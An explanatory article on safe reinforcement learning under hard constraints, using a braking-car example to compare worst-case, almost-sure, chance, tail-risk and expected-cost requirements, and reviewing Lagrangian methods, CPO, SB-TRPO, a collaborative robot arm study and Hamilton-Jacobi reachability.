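# Safe reinforcement learning under hard constraints: reaching goals while never entering forbidden regions

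## Reaching a goal without ever entering a forbidden region

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, a vehicle or a program, learns by trial and error how to act. At each time step, the agent observes a state s (for a car, its position and speed) and chooses an action, such as pressing the brake. The world then moves to a new state and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, a number below one, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Mathematicians call this model of states, actions, chance transitions and rewards a Markov decision process.

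That objective doesn't rule anything out. A designer can subtract reward for a collision, but training then trades collisions off against whatever else earns reward. If a crash costs 100 points and a faster route earns 2 extra points at a 1% risk of crashing, the faster route scores one point higher on average. A larger penalty favors the safer route, but finding the right size is largely guesswork. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without dropping below a set height. A well-chosen penalty did about as well as their own method, which uses an explicit constraint, but the right penalty depended heavily on the task and they saw no clear way to select it beforehand.

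The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes safe reinforcement learning as maximising reward within limits on an average, on a probability or on every state. The strictest limit is a hard constraint, which forbids the agent from ever entering certain states.

Such a task has a failure set, which contains the states the agent must never enter (for example, all positions inside an obstacle), and a target set, which contains the states that count as reaching the goal. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) describes each set by a function whose sign indicates whether a state belongs to it. The failure margin g(s) is positive exactly when s is in the failure set, and the target margin l(s) is negative or zero exactly when s is in the target set. Both sets matter because either half of the task is easy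 alone. Hsu and colleagues point out, for example, that a robot can usually stay safe by standing still forever.

Suppose a car is driving at speed v towards a wall that blocks the road, with d metres between its bumper and the wall. The failure set is every state with d below zero, so we can use g(s) = −d. If the goal is to stand still within 3 m of the wall, l(s) can be the larger of d − 3 and v. This mixes metres with metres per second, which is fine as long as only the sign of l(s) matters.

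### Collision-free and already doomed

Suppose the car is 35 m from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 400/10 = 40 m, so even with full braking from this instant it hits the wall at √(400 − 2·5·35), or about 7 m/s. No policy can prevent the collision, even though the car has not yet touched anything and its failure margin of −35 is well within the safe range.

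Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, treat reaching a goal without ever entering a forbidden region as the basic problem of safety-critical control. In their example, a car on a motorway nears stopped traffic. Accelerating causes no immediate collision, but it can carry the car into a state from which braking can no longer prevent one. An agent that checks only whether its next state is free of obstacles will allow the acceleration and detect the problem several steps later, when a collision is unavoidable.

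What the agent needs to know is the worst failure margin that lies ahead if it does its best from now on. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write this safety value as

V(s) = min over π of max over t of g(sₜ).

The inner maximum is the danger at the worst moment of a run, and the outer minimum is the lowest value of that danger that any policy can achieve. For the car, V is v²/(2a) − d, which at 20 m/s gives +5 when the wall is 35 m away and −5 when it is 45 m away. The safe set is the set of states with V(s) ≤ 0, from which at least one policy can avoid the failure set forever. (Yu and colleagues call this the largest feasible set and use "safe set" for all states outside the failure set.) The states from which a crash is unavoidable extend 10 m back from the wall at 10 m/s, 40 m at 20 m/s and 90 m at 30 m/s. The formula is this short only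 because the car moves in one dimension; for most systems, researchers must compute the safe set numerically or learn it.

Whether a state belongs to the safe set depends on the physics, not on the policy being followed. Yu and colleagues define the feasible set of a policy, by contrast, as the states from which that policy never enters the failure set. A policy that never brakes harder than 3 m/s², perhaps for passengers' comfort, needs about 67 m to stop from 20 m/s. If the car is 50 m from the wall at that speed, it is in the safe set because harder braking would avoid a collision, but it is outside this policy's feasible set because it will hit the wall under this policy.

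With the goal included, the relevant states form the reach-avoid set, the states from which some policy reaches the target set without first entering the failure set. Hsu and colleagues give two reasons why this set differs from the overlap between the safe set and the states that can reach the target. From some states, the agent can either reach the target or stay clear of failure but cannot do both. From others, it cannot avoid failure forever but can reach the target first. Suppose the car's goal were to cross a line 20 m before the wall, at any speed. The car at 35 m, which can no longer avoid the wall, would then count as a success because it crosses the line before it crashes. The requirement to be standing still at the goal rules out such cases, which a careless choice of target set would allow.

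### Five kinds of requirement

Now suppose that 1% of roads are slippery and allow braking at only 4 m/s². The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) notes in its guidance on stopping distance that less adhesion between tyre and pavement means a longer stop. Here the distance grows from 40 m to 400/8 = 50 m. The car is 45 m from the wall and its policy cannot tell which kind of road it is on, so the best it can do is brake fully at once. It then stops 5 m short of the wall on 99% of roads and hits it at √(400 − 2·4·45), about 6.3 m/s, on the other 1%. Whether this is acceptable depends on which requirement the designer has specified.

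A worst-case constraint holds if g(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every time t for every sequence of disturbances within a stated bound, regardless of how probable each sequence is. As Bajcsy and Fisac explain, engineers analyse such problems as a game against an imaginary opponent who picks the disturbances. If the bound includes a braking limit of 4 m/s², the opponent picks that value and the car violates the constraint.

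An almost-sure constraint holds if sₜ stays outside the failure set at all times with probability one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines safety this way because some failures are unacceptable however rare. Whether the constraint holds depends on which outcomes are possible and hardly at all on how likely they are, so the car would still fail if only one road in a million were slippery. The almost-sure and worst-case constraints agree when there is a short list of possible roads, but they differ when a disturbance has no limit. If friction could be arbitrarily low with some tiny probability, no distance from the wall would be enough for an almost-sure guarantee. A worst-case analysis would set a lower bound on friction and not cover anything below it.

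A chance constraint limits the probability of failure to at most δ: P(sₜ is in the failure set for some t) ≤ δ. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a joint chance constraint because it covers the whole run. A 1% limit at each step would be far looser than a 1% limit over the whole run.

A tail-risk constraint limits how bad the bad runs are. Let Z be the total cost of a run, here the speed of impact. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, which Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, define as

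CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) },

and the constraint is CVaR_α(Z) ≤ β for a chosen limit β. In words, it is the average cost over the worst 1 − α share of runs. Notation varies: *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses α for the bad share itself.

Finally, an expected-cost constraint limits the total discounted cost, averaged over all runs: E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξ, where c is the cost of each step and ξ is the budget. Maximizing reward under this constraint gives a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the field's standard model. Researchers have built most of their training methods for CMDPs.

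The table applies all five to the car at 45 m. The limits in the second column are illustrative.

| Requirement | Limit | Result with full braking | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | No collision for any braking limit from 4 to 5 m/s² | Collision at 4 m/s² | No |
| Almost-sure | No collision, with probability 1 | Probability 0.99 | No |
| Chance | Collision probability at most 1% | 1% | Yes, just |
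| Tail-risk | Average impact speed in the worst 5% of runs at most 1 m/s | 1.3 m/s | No |
| Expected-cost | Average impact speed over all runs at most 0.1 m/s | 0.06 m/s | Yes |

Whether the car is acceptable depends on the chosen limits. A chance limit of 0.1% would reject it, and a tail-risk limit of 2 m/s would accept it. The kinds of requirement also respond to different changes. If the slippery roads are replaced with ice that allows only 2 m/s² of braking, the car hits the wall at nearly 15 m/s. The collision probability is still 1%, so the chance constraint is unaffected, but the average impact speed over the worst 1% of runs rises from 6.3 to 14.8 m/s.

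Expected cost is the easiest of the five to misread. Yu and colleagues object that a car must keep its distance at every moment, and that an average can absorb the one moment when it does not. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates a related problem with a toy task in which each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends the run. Under an almost-sure limit of five units, the best policy goes left five times and stops, in every run. Under an average limit of five, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. By simple arithmetic about one run in six then does no damage, and about one in six does ten units or more. (The almost-sure limit in this example still permits five units of damage each time. Certainty about a budget is a separate thing from a budget of zero.)

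A limit on the expected number of steps spent in the failure set also limits the probability of entering it, since that probability can never exceed the expected count. An expected-count limit of 0.01 therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most 1%. The converse does not hold, because an agent that fails in 1% of runs and then stays in the failure set for 50 steps has an expected count of 0.5. Discounting weakens the guarantee. By the formula of Mestres and colleagues, a cost limit designed to keep the failure probability below 1% over a run of 100 steps guarantees only about 1.7% when γ = 0.99 reduces the weight of later steps. If the budget is exactly zero, the expected-cost and almost-sure constraints coincide, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. Oh and colleagues accordingly describe their problem as a limiting case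 of the CMDP. A positive budget allows failures, and *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes a training method for hard constraints, calls such budgets misaligned with the aim of having no violations.

Designers accept positive budgets because ruling out every violation can lower performance. Suppose the car starts further back, so that it can meet any of the five requirements if it brakes early enough. A policy that slows at 4 m/s² from the 50 m mark stops at the wall after 5 seconds on either kind of road. A policy that holds its speed for another 10 m and then brakes as hard as it can takes 4.5 seconds on a dry road, but on one road in a hundred it hits the wall at about 9 m/s. A 1% chance constraint permits the second policy, and an agent rewarded for speed will tend to learn it because it saves half a second on the other 99 roads.

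### How strong the promise is, and where it holds

People often confuse the strength of a safety guarantee with the conditions under which it holds. "Never" and "rarely" describe only its strength. With the same policy, the car at 45 m satisfies the strictest constraint in the table on dry roads, but only a 1% chance constraint over all roads. The number of crashes can be the same under either description.

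The most restrictive condition is that the model must be exact. A policy that starts braking exactly 40 m from the wall is guaranteed to be safe if the braking limit is 5 m/s². If the true limit is 4.9 m/s², the car needs 40.8 m to stop and hits the wall. A guarantee that covers every limit from 4 to 5 m/s² still holds despite this error, but its safe set is smaller and begins 50 m from the wall. At this one speed, a fixed 10 m buffer in front of the wall would have the same effect.

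Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions that a safety guarantee covers. In Bajcsy and Fisac's example of collision avoidance between aircraft, the domain sets how much thrust and what angle of attack the analysis allows each aircraft to use. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a study of driver assistance in motor racing, compares the domain to a social contract between the robot's operator, the public and policymakers.

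A real case from vehicle law is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which sets the terms on which authorities approve automatic emergency braking in cars and vans. Its original text requires a braking demand of at least 5.0 m/s² when a collision is imminent, and a proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' database entry *UN R152* (2026) keeps that figure. A fully laden passenger car must avoid hitting a stationary car from speeds up to 40 km/h, but from 60 km/h it may still hit the other car at 35 km/h. These figures apply on dry roads, in adequate light and with the two vehicles nearly in line. The regulation allows for systems falling short in other conditions, but forbids them to switch themselves off or drastically change their control strategy there. The example car, at 72 km/h, is above the range of 10 to 60 km/h in which the system has to be active.

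A strong guarantee that holds under narrow conditions can therefore protect people less than a weaker one that holds under wide conditions. If a manufacturer guarantees that its cars will never crash on dry roads, but owners also drive on slippery ones, the cars can crash without violating the guarantee. How much the guarantee protects people depends on how often the agent leaves the conditions it covers and whether anything detects this.

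### Safety while learning and safety afterwards

A safety guarantee may cover the finished policy, the training that produces it, or both. A car trained in a simulator can crash thousands of times without harm and still end up with a policy that never crashes, but on a real road each of those crashes would be a real collision. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with constraints that must hold almost surely during training too, and lists planetary exploration and healthcare as fields that need them. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) measures safety during training separately, using the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs divided by the number of training steps. Two methods can produce equally safe policies but have very different cost rates.

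Safe training requires some prior knowledge, because an agent cannot find out by experiment that a state is fatal without visiting it. The theorem of Oh and colleagues assumes that every training run starts inside the safe set and that an error-free safety filter, which replaces dangerous actions before they take effect, already exists. Under those assumptions, the agent never leaves the safe set during training, however bad its policy is. After training, the guarantee covers only the policy and the filter together, because the filter kept the agent safe and the agent may never have learned to avoid danger without it.

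Mestres and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for training. If the first policy meets the constraint, then with high probability every later one violates it by no more than a small amount, which depends on the errors in the learner's estimates. The bound applies to policies, so individual runs can still fail. If each policy along the way has a 1% chance of collision and training takes 10,000 runs, about 100 of them will end in a collision. The team trained its policies in simulation, randomly varying drag, thrust and delays in the drone's simulator because safety in simulation carries over to the world only as far as the simulated conditions include the real ones. They then transferred the policies directly to a humanoid robot and a small drone, and the drone avoided obstacles moving toward it in the hardware test. They acknowledge that the experiments did not meet some of the theorem's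 assumptions, including the required number of runs per update, so the drone's success is evidence about that policy but does not confirm the bound.

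## Limits on expected cost

Eitan Altman set out the theory of the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) in a 1999 book of that name, long before researchers trained neural networks to control robots. With J_r for expected reward and J_c for expected cost, the agent's task is to

maximize J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξ,

where ξ is the budget. For obstacle avoidance, a designer can set c to 1 for every step in the failure set and to 0 everywhere else. A CMDP can also have several costs, each with its own budget.

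Both totals depend linearly on how often the policy takes each action in each state. If the states and actions are few enough to list, finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. As Castellano and colleagues recall in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Altman showed that a policy that uses only the current state can match the expected totals of any policy that also uses the past.

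However, the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short cut that earns 10 points and incurs 40 units of cost, or a detour that earns 6 points and incurs none. Its average cost must not exceed 25. Always taking the short cut would exceed this limit, so the best policy takes it with probability 25/40, or 62.5%, and otherwise takes the detour. This policy earns 8.5 points on average, but it incurs 40 units of cost, more than the limit, in about five of every eight runs.

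### A penalty that adjusts itself

A robot that sees through a camera has far too many states for a linear program, so researchers train a neural network in small steps instead. The Lagrangian method folds the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − ξ).

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, acts as a price per unit of cost. Training alternates between two updates. With λ fixed, the agent improves its policy for the combined reward r − λc. The algorithm then measures the average cost of recent runs and sets

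λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − ξ)),

where η is a small step size. The price rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls while there is budget to spare. The designer no longer has to guess the size of a penalty and only has to state a budget.

The multiplier λ does not always settle. In the delivery example, the two routes score equally at λ = 0.1. When λ is lower, the agent always takes the short cut, which incurs 40 units of cost and raises λ until the agent switches to the detour and λ falls again. With η = 0.001, λ rises by 0.015 or falls by 0.025 at each update, so it keeps crossing 0.1. The agent takes the short cut in 62.5% of updates, so the average cost over all of training is exactly 25. But training never produces the policy that mixes the routes, and the final policy is either over budget or needlessly cautious. Neural networks change more gradually, but they oscillate for the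 same reason.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a quadratic term to the objective used to set the multiplier λ. Without this term, the objective is linear in λ for a fixed policy, so the best λ is zero if the cost is under budget and the highest allowed value if it is over. The quadratic term makes the best λ change continuously. The method also gives extra weight to the runs with the highest costs, so that λ can start to rise before the average cost reaches the budget.

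On simulated four-legged and two-legged robots with a budget of 25, PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to the common training algorithm PPO, was over budget in 38.7% and 41.7% of training updates, respectively. The new method was over budget in 6.7% and 13.0%. PPO-Lagrangian's final policies averaged only 22.5 and 13.5 units, so a table of final results would not have revealed the problem. The new method changed λ about ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian did, which suggests that a quick response matters more than a steady multiplier. On a simulated swimmer, the new method was still over budget in 27% of updates.

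Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, put more emphasis on errors in the estimates of future cost. These estimates are poor early in training, so the updates to λ are unreliable. When λ is too low, the agent can keep choosing actions with high reward and high cost. They address this with an augmented Lagrangian, in which the penalty per additional unit of cost is λ + ρ(Q_c − ξ), or zero if that is negative, where Q_c is the estimated future cost and ρ is a positive constant. This penalty responds immediately when Q_c exceeds ξ, before λ has had time to rise.

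In the delivery example, the ordinary Lagrangian at λ = 0.1 gives every mixture of the two routes the same score, 8.5, whereas an augmented penalty on the average cost makes the 62.5% mixture the single best choice. Cheng and colleagues combined their penalty with a diffusion model, a network that generates an action by removing noise step by step, and met the cost limit on every task they tested. The diffusion model accounts for part of this result, since the same penalty brought no consistent improvement when they added it to a conventional algorithm.

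Some related methods replace the moving multiplier with a penalty on any cost above the budget. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this penalty starts only after the agent has exceeded the budget, which makes training unstable near that limit. They give the agent a small bonus for staying under budget, which turns smoothly into a penalty above it. The bonus has to level off because too much reward for caution can keep the agent from its goal. In their example, a robot has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond but stays so far from the water that it never arrives.

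### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), took a different route to training neural networks under CMDP constraints. They wanted guarantees that hold throughout training, so their algorithm solves a small constrained problem at every update. From the current policy π_k, it looks for the policy π with the highest estimated reward such that

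J_c(π_k) + E[(π(a|s)/π_k(a|s)) · A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ ξ and D_KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

The left-hand side of the first condition estimates the new policy's cost from runs of the old one. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the extra future cost of action a compared with the old policy's average action in state s. The ratio weights each action by how likely the new policy is to take it relative to the old one. The second condition defines the trust region. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is averaged over the states the agent visits.

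The trust region is necessary because the old runs contain only states that the old policy visited. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that estimates from such runs match the true objective in value and slope at the current policy but can be wrong further away. Achiam and colleagues first derived an update that subtracts a penalty for divergence and has stricter guarantees. They replaced the penalty with the trust region because the penalty is so steep when γ is close to 1 that the steps would be tiny.

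Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets the budget, for example at the start of training. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces cost as much as the trust region allows.

The guarantee in *Constrained Policy Optimization* limits how far one update can overshoot:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ ξ + √(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400 times ε. An ε of only 0.02 therefore permits an overshoot of 28. Overshoots in practice are usually much smaller, but the bound by itself promises little.

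### What an average of 25 permits

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from one set of simulated tasks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym at OpenAI in 2019, and Ji and colleagues extended it in 2023 as Safety Gymnasium. In its navigation tasks, a small robot must reach a goal, push a box or drive in circles without touching hazards or leaving a marked area. In its velocity tasks, a simulated animal or walker must move forward below a speed limit. Researchers commonly limit expected cost to 25 per episode.

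A policy can meet a limit of 25 units of expected cost per episode by incurring 25 in every episode, 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the others, or 2,500 in one out of a hundred and none in the others. By Markov's inequality, at most one episode in ten can reach 250, but the limit still allows every episode to incur some cost. If a collision with a person counts as one unit, every episode could contain one. The average is also taken over starting positions, so a robot that always crashes from one corner of the room can meet the limit if it rarely starts there.

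Castellano and colleagues worked this out exactly for their toy task, in which an agent moves left for reward and damage or right to stop. If the agent goes left with probability q at each step, it does q/(1 − q) units of damage on average. Setting this equal to the limit c gives q = c/(1 + c), which is the 5/6 mentioned earlier when c = 5. A fraction 1/(1 + c) of the runs then does no damage, and the damage in the rest has a long tail.

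Their histograms show how widely this policy's damage varies for several values of c, alongside the strict policy's constant five units. Direct calculation shows that with c = 5, a third of the runs exceed five units. Lowering c to 1 reduces that share to 1.6%, but only c = 0 reduces it to zero.

Going left exactly five times avoids this spread, and it does the same five units of damage on average and earns the same reward. Both policies are therefore equally good under the expected-damage limit. However, an agent that looks only at the current state cannot track how many times it has gone left, and the usual training methods for CMDPs produce such agents.

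In a second version of the task, moving left does damage only 60% of the time, and the expected-damage policy goes left with probability c/(0.6 + c). With both limits at five, each policy earns about 8.3 units on average, but the strict policy never earns less than five, while the expected-damage policy earns nothing in about 11% of runs. To follow the strict limit, the agent only has to keep track of the damage it has done.

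### A budget of zero

Setting the cost limit ξ to zero rules out policies that sometimes enter a forbidden region, because the expected-cost constraint is then equivalent to the almost-sure one. But it also makes the same algorithms hard to use. In the Lagrangian method, J_c(π) is never negative, so the multiplier λ can rise but never fall. If λ starts low, the agent stays unsafe for a long time, and if λ rises too high, the agent stays overcautious permanently.

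Dominik Wagner, Ankit Kanwar and Luke Ong demonstrate a different problem with CPO in *SB-TRPO* (December 2025). Their example amounts to an agent in a corridor that can enter a room or stay out. The only reward is in the room, where one of the two possible actions may do damage. The best policy enters and takes the harmless action. An agent in training still takes the harmful action with some probability, so entering more often would raise its expected cost. Training can't reduce that probability to zero, because dropping an action would make the divergence infinite and take the policy outside the trust region. CPO therefore never raises the probability of entering. An agent that starts by entering 10% of the time can never earn more than 10% of the best reward.

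Their alternative, safety-biased trust region policy optimization (SB-TRPO), requires only part of the possible progress on safety at each update. Let c* be the lowest expected cost of any policy in the trust region. The update maximizes reward subject to

J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_k) − β(J_c(π_k) − c*),

where the safety bias β lies between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 40 and the trust region contains a policy with a cost of 30, β = 0.75 requires a cost of at most 32.5. The agent can use the remaining freedom to earn reward. In the corridor, it can use it to make the harmful action rarer inside the room instead of avoiding the room. With β = 1 the rule reduces to CPO, including the recovery step.

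The team proved that, with a finite number of states and actions, the cost under this rule converges to the lowest achievable value. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the highest value possible at that cost. Both results describe the limit of endless training. After any finite number of updates, the agent in the corridor still has some probability of taking the harmful action.

The theorem also assumes that each update solves the problem exactly, which is impossible with a neural network. The practical algorithm computes one step that improves reward and another that reduces cost, then combines them, using just enough of the second to achieve the required reduction. A weaker theorem guarantees that this combined step reduces cost if it is small enough, and that reward does not fall if the cost-reducing step does not point away from higher reward. This theorem still assumes exact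 gradients, but training estimates them from a limited number of runs.

Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO against ten earlier algorithms on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, all with a budget of zero. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation, then the "safe reward", which is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero. TRPO-Lagrangian applies the multiplier method to trust-region updates.

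| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%; 7.5 | 99%; 0.96 | 81%; 11 |
| Point Push | 79%; 0.33 | 77%; −1.2 | 78%; −0.49 |
| Car Push | 71%; 0.38 | 93%; −1.3 | 89%; −0.19 |
| Point Goal | 68%; 1.6 | 86%; −1.3 | 79%; 0.09 |
| Car Goal | 66%; 1.4 | 82%; −0.73 | 75%; 0.23 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%; 860 | 100%; 880 | 60%; 72 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98%; 48 | 99%; −3.8 | 33%; 1.3 |

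CPO is often the safer of the first two, but mainly because it does little. Videos show its car moving back and forth near the center of the circle, or staying out of the area that contains the goal. SB-TRPO does the tasks, but about a third of its episodes on the two Goal tasks contain a violation. Its average cost on Point Goal is 18, below the customary limit of 25, but 68% of the episodes have zero cost, so the others must average about 56.

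The comparison is somewhat biased toward SB-TRPO because the team chose β = 0.75 after trying values from 0.6 to 0.9, while the older algorithms ran with default settings that their designers had not chosen for a budget of zero. Changing β mostly trades safety against reward.

Wagner and colleagues also gave four of the older algorithms a budget of 15. On the swimmer, CPO's share of violation-free episodes fell from 99% to 0.1%, and its reward stayed close to zero. They conclude that a positive budget makes agents less safe without a matching gain in reward. On Car Circle, however, CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3, although its share of violation-free episodes fell from 99% to 54%.

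No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. The team attributes this to noisy estimates and to the cost signal, which is zero until the robot touches a hazard, so the agent learns almost nothing from a near miss. In Car Circle, policies that had become almost perfectly safe sometimes turned unsafe again for a while, because the update does not measure how close a safe policy is to failure. The team recommends adding separate safeguards when the agent is deployed.

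### A robot arm with a collision budget

*Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies expected-cost limits to a real robot, the Indy7, a six-jointed arm that works next to people. The arm must move its gripper to a commanded position while a single depth camera monitors the workspace. The CMDP has four costs, each equal to 1 in a step with a violation and 0 otherwise. They cover collisions of the arm's body, obstacles within 2.5 cm of the tool (when it must not touch anything), gripper speeds above 0.5 m/s, and joint speeds above 80% of the limit. The team trained the policy entirely in simulation with P3O, one of the methods that penalize cost above the budget.

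Alongside the learned policy, a second network called the safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. When the estimate is below 0.8, a classical controller refines the policy's output and positions the gripper to within about 0.01 mm in open space. When it is above 0.8, the learned policy steers the arm directly, moving it away from the obstacle. On the real arm, with a fixed obstacle in the middle of the workspace, the gripper went around the obstacle and took a wider detour when the tool also had to stay clear. Each update took about 6 milliseconds.

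The published collision rates come from simulation. In sets of 50 trials, the arm never hit a fixed obstacle, but it collided in 6% of trials when the obstacle moved at 0.2 m/s and in 36% at 0.4 m/s. A classical controller that knew the obstacle's exact position still collided in 18% of trials at the higher speed, so faulty perception probably doesn't explain all the collisions. In 20,000 other ten-second episodes, the arm's body collided in 0.42% when the tool also had to avoid contact. Even this low average amounts to about three collisions in every two hours of continuous operation.

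### Costs that can be traded

Expected-cost limits suit costs that add up across runs. If a company operates a thousand delivery robots, its bill for electricity and worn tyres is close to a thousand times the average per robot, and light use of one robot makes up for heavy use of another. A limit on the average is then exactly what the company wants, and a limit on every run would rule out useful trade-offs. Wagner and colleagues accept budgets for wear and resource use, and give the example of a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out. That example fits less well, because a low average does not help a robot whose battery dies halfway through a mission.

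The robot arm can tolerate a joint briefly exceeding 80% of its speed limit from time to time, because that threshold leaves a 20% margin, but a collision with a person is unacceptable. The CMDP represents both costs in the same form and distinguishes them only by the budgets the designer chooses.

If no policy can avoid every violation, a zero-violation problem has no solution, but a CMDP with a large enough budget still does. Lee and colleagues chose the CMDP because it was simple to implement and close to the widely used PPO. They also considered limiting tail risk, but decided against it because it would have needed extra networks and tuning.

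A positive budget can also help an agent learn at all. Wagner and colleagues found that before learning could progress, agents had to be allowed a cost of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on Point Push, and well below 1 on the velocity and circle tasks. They count this against positive budgets, because a budget set this way depends on the task and the algorithm rather than on how much harm is acceptable. This objection is sound for collisions, but it does not apply to energy or wear, where the designer can base the budget on an electricity bill or a maintenance schedule.

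## The safe set: computed on a grid, then learned

The failure margin g(s) rises as the agent approaches an obstacle, so it indicates danger before a collision, unlike a cost that stays at zero until contact. The safety value V(s) indicates danger even earlier because it measures the worst margin to come. Control theorists have computed safety values since the 1990s using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

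The method rests on a Bellman equation. The worst margin from now on is either the present margin or the worst margin from the next state on, whichever is higher:

V(s) = max{ g(s), min over a of V(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows action a. A maximum replaces the usual sum of rewards, so a single bad moment fixes the value.

In continuous time the equation becomes a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name:

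0 = max{ g(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + min over a of ∇V · f(s, a) },

where f is the rate at which the state changes. Either the worst moment is now and V equals g, or it lies ahead and V stays constant along the best path. (The full theory adds an opponent who picks disturbances.)

### Nearly exact, up to about five dimensions

A solver lays a grid over the states, sets V equal to g at every grid point and then applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, interpolating where s′ falls between points. After k rounds, V(s) is the worst margin within the next k steps. For a car that can brake at 5 m/s², the first round marks only the states about to hit the wall. Later rounds extend the region where a crash is unavoidable until it begins 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and after that nothing changes. The errors come from the grid spacing and the time step, which the solver can make as small as computing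 power allows.

The grid becomes too large as variables are added. With 100 points per variable, the car's distance and speed need 10,000 points. Five variables need 10 billion, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each, and a sixth raises that to four terabytes. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) reports that a problem with two variables and 160 points along each took about a second on a 2016 laptop. A pursuit game with three variables and 80 points along each took nearly six minutes. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about five continuous state variables. The Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, has 37 degrees of freedom, so even two grid points for each would make 137 billion points, not counting velocities.

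### Why learning needs a different equation

A neural network can represent a value function without a grid. Training starts from an arbitrary guess and repeatedly moves V(s) toward the right-hand side of the Bellman equation at states the agent has visited. For ordinary rewards this works because the update is a contraction, meaning that if two guesses differ by at most D at every state, they differ by at most γD after one update. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess.

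The undiscounted safety equation lacks this property. If a car is permanently parked 1 m from the wall, its margin is −1 and its next state is the same as its present one, so the equation reads V = max{−1, V}. The true value, −1, satisfies this, but so does any larger number, such as +5. If a network's initial guess is +5, the error is zero and training does not correct it. Akametalu and colleagues note that the same happens across a whole grid, where any constant above all the margins solves the equation. Grid solvers avoid this problem by starting from V = g. When Akametalu's team started from zero instead, the undiscounted iteration did not converge.

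Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, removed the spurious solutions with a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ max{ g(s), min over a of V(s′) }.

The term 1 − γ can be read as the probability that the run ends after the current step, in which case only the current margin counts. Taking a minimum or maximum never increases the difference between two guesses, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so the update is a contraction. For the parked car with γ = 0.9, one update lowers the wrong guess from +5 to +4.4, and further updates keep lowering it toward −1.

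With this equation, standard algorithms such as Q-learning can estimate safety values from sampled transitions, without a model of the physics. The equation became the usual starting point for learning these values. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a variant with a tighter contraction, which converges faster. Discounted operators are still used, for example in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026).

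### The discounted value is too optimistic

The discounted value V_γ is at most the true value V in every state. Substituting V into the right-hand side of the discounted equation gives (1 − γ)g + γV, because V = max{g, min V′}. This is at most V, because g ≤ V. The update also preserves order, meaning that a lower input never gives a higher output, so applying it again never raises the function. Because the update is a contraction, repeated updates converge to V_γ, which is therefore also at most V.

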